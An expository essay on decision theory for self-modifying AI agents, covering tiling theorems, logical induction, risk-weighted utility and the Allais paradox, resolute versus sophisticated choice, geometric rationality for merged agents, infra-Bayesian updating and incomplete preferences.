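Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, does not require this foresight. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains it as a market in which each mathematical statement is a stock. The stock's price on a given day acts as the statement's probability, while a slow process of deduction reveals which statements are theorems. The prices only have to prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, so they don't have to be perfectly coherent.

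A form of self-trust follows. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of a statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. Then, roughly and for large n,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is above p) ≥ p.

Suppose the inductor regularly priced statements at 0.5 on the condition that it would later price them above 0.7. A trader could buy at 0.5 whenever the condition was going to hold and sell later for more than 0.7. To prevent unlimited profits of this kind, the inductor must learn to defer to its later self, even though it can't yet do the calculations its later self will have done.

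This guarantee holds only in the long run, and the inductor's early prices can be almost anything. It also concerns beliefs, whereas an agent choosing a successor needs to trust the successor's actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to address this with a condition that links the value an agent expects from a particular action to the value it expects from "whatever I end up doing". A logical inductor probably satisfies the condition, because a trader could profit from any lasting difference between the two. A causal decision theorist violates it when playing matching pennies against a powerful predictor, because it keeps losing while calculating that the other side of the coin would have won. Demski reports a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, but the proof assumes an account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

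In a reply to readers of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that designers should try to prove safety properties of the whole system instead of each action. One reader suggested avoiding the problem by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed, so that the system never fully rewrites itself. Demski replied that if we don't know what algorithm training has produced, we can't rule out agents within it that have their own views about self-improvement.

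### Demski's tiling theorems

*Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, proves three theorems about updateless agents. All three need a fairness assumption, which again rules out environments that treat agents differently because of their internal design. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, for example, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Formally, two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility.

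The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. For example, if a robot would use a soldering iron to change how it responds to an alarm, it could instead pretend to use the iron and then respond in the new way. Under the fairness assumption, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski finds this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with one calculation and never has to trust a later decision-maker. It also isn't feasible to build a powerful agent this way.

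The other two theorems concern an agent that chooses each action separately, using its prior, while uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then forgets which one it pressed and must choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability r, the expected payoff is 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) dollars for green, so it prefers red whenever r is above two-thirds. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses its whole policy at once.

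The second theorem assumes that such coordination failures never happen, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski calls this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about how it will decide. Each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. Let V(a, b) be the expected utility of doing a now and b in some other situation, and let V(a) be the expected utility of doing a now and leaving the other choice to the agent's usual procedure. Suppose a modification looks from the outside like the action a₀ and forces the response b₀ in the other situation. Then

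value of the modification = V(a₀, b₀) ≤ the highest V(a, b) ≤ the highest V(a),

where a ranges over actions that don't modify the agent. The equality is another fairness assumption, and the first inequality holds because no pair of actions can be better than the best pair. The second inequality says that the agent does at least as well by leaving the other choice to itself as by fixing it now.

That inequality rests on three assumptions. The agent knows that it will follow the same rule in the other situation, though not which action the rule will select. It is certain that its action there will also belong to the best pair. And it values "whatever action my calculation of the best pair selects" at least as highly as the best pair itself. Demski compares this last assumption, called Faith in Joint Argmax, to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem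 is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't have to foresee its actions, but Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating that principle.

An agent that overestimates how good its later choices will be also satisfies the assumption. It would refuse even a modification that corrected a real fault, so the theorem applies to overconfident agents as well as to those whose trust in themselves is justified.

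*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, so no modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. This bound is reassuring for a single decision, but small errors can still matter over many decisions, as they do for bounded agents that gradually damage their own goals.

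A more realistic theorem would also have to deal with agents that haven't finished thinking. Demski starts from logical induction, but it fits badly with updatelessness, because an updateless agent keeps relying on its prior and a logical inductor's early beliefs are nearly arbitrary. Demski wants an agent that acts as if it had updated on the results of its thinking, unless it has a good reason not to. It is not yet clear how to state this requirement exactly. A policy normally assigns actions to observations, but an agent that thinks for longer can change its beliefs without observing anything new. If we treat its full set of beliefs as the observation, the statement describing them is much longer than any statement it has yet assigned a probability to.

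Progress since then has been gradual. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. In it, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain. In *coherent care* (February 2026), Demski was still deciding what the next theorem should be. A project description from MATS, a research mentoring programme, presents a related question: when should a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress trust one representing the progress of AI?

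### Expectations without complete worlds

Demski has also argued for changing what expected utility is about. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) criticises a view it calls reductive utility. On this view, beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe, and utility is a function that gives each description a number, which a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy.

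This view is demanding for an agent that is part of the world. For example, an agent that cares about beauty would need a utility function that could identify beautiful things from a description of every particle. If the agent later learned that the world isn't made of particles, it would have to rebuild the function.

The requirement that utility be computable also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world can stop once it reaches a day when the agent presses the button. But if the agent never presses it, the program will run forever, because no finite part of the history shows that the button will stay unpressed.

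The alternative is Jeffrey's decision theory, the one behind the mountain-climbing example, with axioms from the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Its propositions, which Demski calls events, can always leave some details open, and complete worlds need not exist at all. The main requirement is that the expectations fit together. If events A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

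An agent can meet this requirement in the button case. Suppose it thinks it will press the button on the first day with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/8, and so on, halving each day. These add up to 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never will. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. If the second day also passes without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent will press it without ever having to evaluate an infinite history.

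The case is harder if waiting brings some benefit. Each day, the agent may leave the task to its future self, trusting that self to press the button eventually. Demski accepts that an agent based on logical induction could do this forever, and so never get what it wants, while its beliefs remained coherent. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever learn whether it stops procrastinating.

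A reviewer of the post agreed that preferences shouldn't be defined over physical descriptions, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hinted at a solution. The framework doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events or how its expectations should change as it learns. The reviewer pointed to another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which deals with changing descriptions of the world and keeps a utility function, but replaces ordinary expectations with a more cautious kind.

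The reviewer also doubted that the framework makes uncomputable preferences manageable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button if and when it halts. We can simulate what happens on any given day, but no program can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed. The agent's expected utility is then as uncomputable as its utility function. Demski replied to such doubts that he wanted to allow as many coherent preferences as possible, to avoid ruling out some that humans have.

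Demski calls the proposal orthodox because the agent still chooses the action with the highest expected utility. However, the proposal drops the requirement that these expectations be averages of a utility function over fully described worlds.

### Which difficulties are specific to expected utility

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove, whatever its preferences, so a satisficer would face the same obstacle as a maximiser if it required proof that its successor would do well enough.

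*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves an equally general result. If a test for whether to replace a program with a proposed new version must always finish, it cannot accept all improvements and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when its input is 0, and scores 0 otherwise, and that the present program scores 0. One can then construct a new version that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts it and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. If the test accepts the new version, it has accepted a program that is no better than the old one, and if it rejects the new version, it has rejected an improvement.

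The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some possible behaviour scores higher than another. It doesn't require the score to be a utility or the agent to average anything. The result also covers randomised tests that are wrong at most a third of the time, and procedures that only have to pick one improvement from a list that contains some.

But the theorem rules out only a perfect test. A test that rejected every change would never accept a bad one, so an agent can avoid bad changes if it is willing to miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that an agent with a time limit and a finite list of candidates can run them all and pick one that does better within the limit. This guarantees better performance only within the limit, and they construct a series of updates that each raise the score within the limit while lowering the true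 score.

Theories that drop independence or completeness but still describe choices as between known lotteries share expected utility maximisation's idealisation of placing the agent outside the world. The difficulty most specific to expected utility is the need for a utility function over complete worlds. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework removes that need while still maximising expectations.

These problems therefore weaken the claim that EU maximisation is stable, but do little to change how it ranks against its rivals. The theorem about realistic agents covers agents that foresee their successors' policies, and its closest substitute for agents without this foresight requires them to judge the quality of their later choices almost as well as if they had it. Demski's theorems cover only agents that maximise expected utility, so they can't show whether other kinds would do better or worse. *Seeking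 Collaborators* proposes future work on whether quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best, can be made to approve successors like themselves.

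## Agents whose preferences violate the independence axiom

Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to this pattern in 1953. No expected utility maximiser that cares only about the money can have both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller.

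The Allais pattern of preferences violates independence because the two pairs of options differ only in a component that both options in a pair share, which is an 89% chance of $1 million in the first pair and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. If an agent with such preferences could rewrite itself and still keep them, EU maximisers would not be the only agents whose preferences are stable under self-modification.

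### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory that permits the Allais pattern. Expected utility theory describes an agent by its utilities and its probabilities. Buchak adds a third attitude, which is how much the agent cares about what happens in the worse cases compared with the better ones. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

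u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The worst outcome's utility counts in full, because the agent is sure to get at least that much. Each possible improvement is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement and r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4, so the agent is cautious.

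Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p².

| Option | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 million | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

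The agent takes the certain million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second. In both pairs, the chance of $5 million adds 0.01 to the riskier option's value, but the chance of winning anything is one percentage point lower. The drop from 100% to 99% in the first pair subtracts 0.0199, while the drop from 11% to 10% in the second subtracts only 0.0021.

### Three ways of choosing in a tree

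The problem arises when the agent chooses after some of the uncertainty has been resolved. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) adapts a version in which the agent draws one of a hundred tickets. Tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million. If the ticket is between 90 and 100, the agent learns this and then chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 100.

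Before the draw, the agent prefers the certain million, since that plan scores 1 and the plan to gamble scores 0.9901. If the ticket turns out to be above 89 and the agent considers only what can still happen, it switches to the gamble. The gamble now has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million, so it scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million.

Different utilities could make the agent prefer the certain million at this point. It would then depart from its original preference in the second Allais pair, where tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing and the later choice is exactly the same. An agent that makes the same later choice in both trees will depart from its original preference in one of them.

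Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling this conflict. A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow that plan later. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. A resolute agent makes the best overall plan and carries it out. Suppose that, before the draw, each agent can pay a fee to make the later gamble unavailable, and that the fee lowers its utility by 0.005 whatever happens.

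| Agent | Pays the fee? | Choice if the ticket is above 89 | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No, because it expects to keep to its plan | Gamble | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Yes, because it expects to gamble otherwise | Certain $1 million | 0.995 |
| Resolute | No, because it will keep to its plan anyway | Certain $1 million | 1 |

The sophisticated agent would pay a fee of up to 0.0099. For a machine, the fee could represent the resources needed to rewrite its own code, so a sophisticated agent with these preferences will rewrite itself into a different kind of agent whenever doing so takes few enough resources.

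The agent can also be money-pumped, because it pays a fee to end up with a million that it could have had for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a tree of this form to argue for independence. This pump works even on an agent that foresees everything that will happen, whereas foresight defeats the simplest pump against circular preferences.

Buchak discusses another awkward case, raised as an objection by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Suppose the sophisticated agent is about to choose between the certain million and the original gamble. Someone offers to tell it first whether the ticket is above 89, and to add a bonus worth 0.001. If the agent accepts, it will choose the gamble if it learns that the ticket is above 89, so accepting is worth 0.9911, less than the 1 it would get by refusing and taking the million. It therefore turns down free information and a bonus, although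 accepting both and then taking the million would have been worth 1.001.

Buchak replies that this better plan is not available to a sophisticated agent. Sophisticated choice is reasonable if we view a person as a series of selves who can influence one another but can't choose for one another. When two people each do the best they can given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than necessary, we usually call them unfortunate rather than irrational. Those who think of a person as a single agent over time should prefer resolute choice, which avoids the loss. Buchak doesn't decide between the two views, but agrees that a naive agent is irrational.

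The defence of the sophisticated agent depends on its being unable to choose for its later self, but an agent that can edit its own code can often do this. So even if sophisticated choice is rational for people, we should not expect a self-modifying machine to keep choosing that way.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is an unacceptable way to avoid the problem. Suppose the ticket is above 89 and the resolute agent takes the million. If it still prefers the gamble, it is following a plan that suited its preferences before the draw but goes against its preference at the moment of choice. If it no longer prefers the gamble, it has avoided the problem by changing its preferences, which doesn't show that there was nothing wrong with its original ones.

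One might instead say that adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. Gustafsson answers that removing an ability is an extra option, which belongs in the decision tree and may have a cost. The sophisticated agent binds itself by paying for this option, and stays unbound if the fee is above 0.0099.

Alternatively, the agent may care about keeping to its plans, so that "a million, as planned" and "a million" are different outcomes. Gustafsson thinks this preference is itself irrational. Having adopted a plan gives you no reason to follow it once your reasons for adopting it have gone, and caring about an opportunity you have already lost means caring about a sunk cost.

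Defenders of resolute choice reply that the dilemma misdescribes the agent's preferences, which were always about whole plans, including the parts that chance has since ruled out, and haven't changed. Thoma shows how this could work. The agent keeps its earlier ranking of the complete gambles after the draw, and only the ranking we use to judge its choice changes. We can ask whether the agent is getting the best of the prospects still open, or whether its choice completes the best of the prospects it had at the start. Hammond's theorem requires the agent both to choose node by node and to end up with the plan it would have picked in advance. Thoma argues that choosing node by node is plausible as a requirement only if we judge by the prospects still open, and that keeping to the plan is plausible only if we judge by the prospects at the start, so neither standard shows that an agent with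 the Allais preferences is irrational.

But Thoma also finds a weakness in both standards. If nothing else constrains preferences over whole gambles, they can be very strange. Suppose someone offers you a free coffee on the train if it rains. You like coffee, but you have a strong basic desire for prospects that turn out the same whatever happens, so you refuse. Refusing means you miss the coffee if it rains and gain nothing if it doesn't, yet it satisfies your strongest desire. Buchak's formula forbids such refusals, but someone who defends it by treating preferences over gambles as basic will struggle to explain why they should be forbidden.

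Gustafsson's dilemma matters less for predicting what a machine will do than for judging whether a person is rational. An agent that changes its preferences so that it will take the million may be admitting that the old ones were faulty. To predict its behaviour, though, we need to know what its new preferences will be, and the dilemma doesn't imply that they will be those of an EU maximiser.

### Whether a resolute agent would keep its way of choosing

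Before the draw, a risk-weighted agent values a resolute successor, which will keep to its plan, at 1 and a successor that will decide afresh at 0.9901. It also values an EU maximiser with the same utilities at only 0.9901, because that successor will take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 1.09. The agent therefore prefers the resolute successor, and an agent that is already resolute has no reason to change.

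After the draw, the agent may get another chance to rewrite itself. If it now judges successors by what can still happen, it will build one that gambles, because 1.65 is more than 1. To be reflectively stable, it must judge successors by their place in the original plan, as it does other actions. An agent that does this is stable in how it chooses, though the succession theorem doesn't cover it.

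The successor also has to inherit the point at which the plan began. A reader in a 2026 discussion of independence disliked resolute choice for this reason, because it adds a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy. The choice of moment can change everything. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent will face the tree in which tickets 1 to 89 pay a million or the one in which they pay nothing. Before the toss, it compares three policies for what to do if the ticket is above 89:

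- Take the certain million in both trees: 0.555² = 0.308.
- Gamble in both trees: 0.545² + 0.1² = 0.307.
- Take the million in the first tree and gamble in the second, as in the Allais pattern: 0.55² + 0.05² = 0.305.

An agent that plans before the toss therefore chooses the certain million in both trees, as a cautious EU maximiser might. An otherwise identical agent that plans just after the toss shows the Allais pattern.

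This happens because an agent that squares probabilities never ranks a mixture of different lotteries above all of its components. If it chooses its whole policy at the start from a finite list, its choice therefore fits some utility function, and an observer who sees it carry out the policy can't tell it from an EU maximiser.

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that even an agent that rejects the independence axiom should treat gambles almost as an expected utility maximiser would, if it expects to face many independent gambles whose results add up and don't vary too widely. His reason was that the total will probably be close to its expected value. The argument doesn't apply when gains and losses compound, or when a single decision is large enough to outweigh the rest.

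### Geometric rationality and merged agents

Some agents instead strictly prefer certain mixtures, as the manager with the spare concert ticket does. Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality describes an agent as a group of utility functions, each of which should have a share of influence. The agent evaluates a lottery by taking the weighted geometric mean of its expected utilities under these functions. With two equally weighted functions, the agent ranks lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities. The product is small if either number is small, so the agent tries not to neglect either function.

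In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, in which case they will go there. We can supply some numbers:

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 |

If California isn't possible, Atlanta scores 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and Boston scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so they choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, planning to fall back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected 0.6 and Bob 0.84, for a product of 0.504. Planning to fall back on Boston gives them 0.5 and 0.9, for a product of 0.45. They now choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well if California is possible. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference.

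If the job falls through, a trader might offer to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse because they still count the possibility in which Bob went to California. Without this updateless reasoning, they would accept the trade.

One critic proposed that the description of each outcome include whether Bob got the job offer, so that an ordinary utility function can favour Atlanta when there is no offer. This works for one decision, but the utilities would have to change if the chance of an offer changed. If the chance were 10%, for example, Atlanta would score 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.266 and Boston 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, so the couple would choose Boston. Another critic said that Bob should compensate Alice with money instead, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that the decision in the example is too large for efficient compensation.

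The AI researcher Richard Ngo applies the idea to agents that merge. Suppose Alice and Bob are EU maximisers whose utilities equal the amount of cake they each get. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under assumptions that look reasonable, that a merged EU maximiser must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight then gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and the slightest outside incentive could decide who does. Alice and Bob might prefer a merged agent that tosses a coin, but an EU maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

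The paperclip and staple maximisers that merged earlier avoided this by building an agent that maximises the number of whichever product it has less of. That agent is an EU maximiser, but it violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose it could toss a coin to make either 1,100 paperclips or 1,100 staples, instead of making 500 of each. Both creators would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 550, but the merged agent scores the toss at zero and refuses.

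Critics of Ngo's example pointed out that an agent whose utility is proportional to cake will be content with a fair chance of getting all of it. Two such agents can toss a coin before merging and then build an EU maximiser for the winner. If baking for one of them sometimes takes fewer resources than baking for the other, they can do even better with a merged agent that gives each cake to whoever takes fewer resources to supply. More generally, if no other policy would make both better off, the merged agent's policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, assuming they can randomise.

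Ngo answers that real parties can't simply choose any point on that frontier. The loser of the toss has a reason to back out, each party has a reason to lie about its utilities, and neither will want to hand the other complete control and rely on a promise. They may therefore prefer a procedure that leaves each with some power, such as "I cut, you choose", even if it is less efficient. If this is right, ordinary bargaining could lead EU maximisers to create a successor that isn't one. But two machines that could verify each other's code and enforce the result of a coin toss would have much less reason to create such a successor.

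*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Lee, Kondor and Ngo, represents each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They prove that no weighted average of the distributions in a group of agents can make every member strictly better off, but that a weighted geometric mean can, provided there are at least three possible outcomes. This supports Ngo's view that averaging is a poor way to combine agents, though the result depends on the paper's measure of how well off a member is.

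### Planning for the worst of several probabilities

Independence can also fail when an agent doesn't know the odds. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences.

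An agent that considers every possible mix of black and yellow and ranks bets by their lowest expected value will choose this way. A bet on red is worth $33.33 whatever the mix, while a bet on black may be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is always worth $66.67, while "red or yellow" may be worth only $33.33. This agent also prefers some mixtures of bets to the bets themselves. Letting a coin decide whether to bet on black or on yellow guarantees an expected $33.33, although either bet may be worth nothing.

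Such an agent needs a rule for learning. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, describes the two standard ones. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every probability distribution in the set. Maximum likelihood updating first throws out all the distributions except those that made the observation most probable. (Kovach's own rule keeps any distribution that made it probable enough.)

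Full Bayesian updating can make the agent abandon its plans. Suppose it must choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" after learning whether the ball is yellow. It plans to choose "black or yellow". If the ball isn't yellow, the updated probability of black may be anywhere from zero to two-thirds, and that of red anywhere from one-third to 1. In the worst case, a bet on black is worth nothing and a bet on red is worth $33.33, so the agent switches to "red or yellow", a change it would have paid to prevent before the observation.

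Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents too small to model their whole environment, uses a different update. For each distribution P, the agent remembers how likely P made the observation and what P implied it would have received otherwise. After observing E, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

the minimum over P of [P(E) × EU(a, given E) + P(not E) × EU(the plan, given not E)].

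In the urn, both bets pay $100 on yellow. If b is the probability of black, the probability of yellow is 2/3 − b. Choosing black is therefore worth 100b + 100(2/3 − b) = $66.67 whatever b is. Choosing red is worth 100/3 + 100(2/3 − b), which falls to $33.33 when there are no yellow balls. The agent keeps to its plan even if it doesn't remember making one, because the record of what it might have received leads it to the same choice.

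Kosoy acknowledges that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and says the main novelty is combining it with reinforcement learning theory. In the urn example, the agent has reason to build a successor that uses this update rather than one that updates each distribution separately, so it is stable in a way the usual worst-case agent isn't. But like an updateless agent, it must keep judging by the beliefs it started with. Kosoy accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning, and would then need a different kind of update.

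### The 2026 dispute over growth rates

*On The Independence Axiom* (Ihor, 2026), a post on LessWrong, compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove that postulate from the others, then found consistent geometries without it. The post argues that independence is likewise sufficient but not necessary to prevent exploitation, because a resolute agent can violate it without being exploited. The post originally said the same of sophisticated agents, but the author added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that such agents may pay for what they could have had for free.

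The post's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose you can repeatedly bet on a fair coin flip that adds 50% to your stake or takes away 40%. The average return is 5% a round. But if you stake all your wealth each time, one win and one loss multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so you will almost certainly be ruined in the long run. If you stake a quarter of your wealth each time, one win and one loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6% a round. Ergodicity economics recommends maximising this long-run growth rate.

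Staking a quarter isn't evidence that an agent violates independence. An EU maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth would stake the same amount, and it satisfies independence by definition. Sticking to a plan isn't evidence of a violation either, because EU maximisers also stick to their plans.

The author replied that the two agents differ when gains are added instead of multiplied. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and can take a bet with an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse, because 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1. An agent following ergodicity economics would accept, because it treats repeated bets of fixed size as additive and maximises the average gain. The second agent's preference between two gambles can therefore depend on whether the component they share is additive or multiplicative, which the author regards as a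 violation of independence. A critic answered that risking half your wealth is a bad way to make it grow, and that the two rules give nearly the same results for small bets.

The disagreement is partly about what the agent ranks. Independence concerns preferences over lotteries, and in this debate the outcomes are amounts of wealth. If an agent ranks the same lottery over final wealth differently depending on the process behind it, it doesn't have a ranking of these lotteries, so independence doesn't apply. If we include the process in the outcome, its preferences may satisfy the axiom. Another reader thought the agent violated completeness instead, because no single transformation of wealth suits both additive and multiplicative gambles. The author answered that each gamble can have its own transformation, but did not resolve another reader's question about what the agent should do if it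 doesn't know which kind of bet it will face next. Buchak's agent is a much clearer example of an agent that violates independence.

The post is also unconvincing about the Allais and Ellsberg patterns. It argues that people can reasonably take more risk when they have a large safety net. As a reader noticed, the Allais pattern goes the other way: people play safe when the shared component is $1 million and take the risk when it is nothing. For Ellsberg's urn, the post says that unknown odds reduce the expected growth rate. Its formula for someone who bets a fraction f of their wealth with a probability p of winning is

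p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The growth rate is a linear function of p, so averaging it over different values of p gives the same result as using the average value. The post incorrectly describes it as concave, which would mean that uncertainty about p lowers the growth rate.

### Whether new descriptions can rescue the axiom

Thornley also argued that the Allais preferences need not violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is more disappointing than getting nothing when you probably would have anyway, so the two are different outcomes. *On The Independence Axiom* replied that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, we can no longer use the axiom to show that a choice is irrational.

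The disappointment explanation, at least, can be tested. One reader suggested replacing the money with a donation to charity and never revealing the result of the gamble. Another said they would still choose the certain donation in the first pair and the larger, less likely one in the second, though a single reply is weak evidence. The same test is easy to imagine for a machine, since a paperclip maximiser that cares only about the number of paperclips has no disappointment to include in the description of its outcomes.

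The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a more general redescription that doesn't mention feelings. It gives each outcome a new utility that depends on the gamble it belongs to. In the Allais example, the gamble worth 0.9901 to Buchak's agent has an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Pettigrew's method gives the $1 million a new utility of 1.09 and the $5 million a new utility of 0.2. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is then 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, the same as its value to Buchak's agent.

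Buchak accepts that the method is consistent but objects that the new utilities don't measure anything recognisable. In this example, $5 million has a much lower new utility than $1 million, although the agent prefers $5 million. Adding the same amount to all the original utilities, which should make no difference, can also change the order of the new ones.

Gustafsson would limit redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The axiom would then rule out some preferences again, but anyone using it to predict an AI system would have to assume that the system will care only about differences that are rational to care about.

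Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether agents that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a market full of AI agents that decide in different ways. This question doesn't depend on what is rational. One reply was that the answer depends on how we measure success. Agents that maximise their expected resources will do best on average across all the ways the market could go. But the coin that pays 50% or costs 40% shows that almost all such agents can be ruined even when their average wealth is the highest.

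## Agents with incomplete preferences

Unlike an agent with the Allais preferences, an agent with incomplete preferences can't rank every pair of lotteries. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) gives the example of someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and doesn't prefer either. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

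An agent with no preference between X and Y is indifferent if every improvement to either one, however small, makes the agent prefer the improved option. The agent has a gap if some improvement or worsening of either one still leaves the agent without a preference. Its preferences are incomplete if it has at least one gap.

An agent's choices can reveal gaps in its preferences, even though it has to choose something. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as having no preference if its choice varies. Suppose a customer varies between pistachio and mint ice cream, varies between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, but mint with chips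 would need a higher utility than plain mint.

Readers of the 2023 post suggested several ways a capable AI system could end up with gaps in its preferences. Comparing every pair of options might take too much computation. The system might learn its values from people, who have such gaps themselves. Or its designers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade it faced. Another reader was sceptical and expected an advanced system to think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which it valued more, at least when the stakes were high.

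### Several utility functions at once

In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that much of expected utility theory survives without completeness. Under suitable conditions, some utility function agrees with every preference the agent does have, though it also ranks options between which the agent has a gap. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a fuller description in 2004. If an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

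L is at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function in U.

Suppose U contains two functions. The first scores the egg 5 and the album 1, and the second scores the egg 1 and the album 5. A dollar adds 0.1 to each score. The egg with the dollar then scores 5.1 on the first function and 1.1 on the second, so the first still ranks it above the album, the second still ranks it below, and the agent still prefers neither. Both functions rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone. If U contains only one function, the agent is an ordinary EU maximiser.

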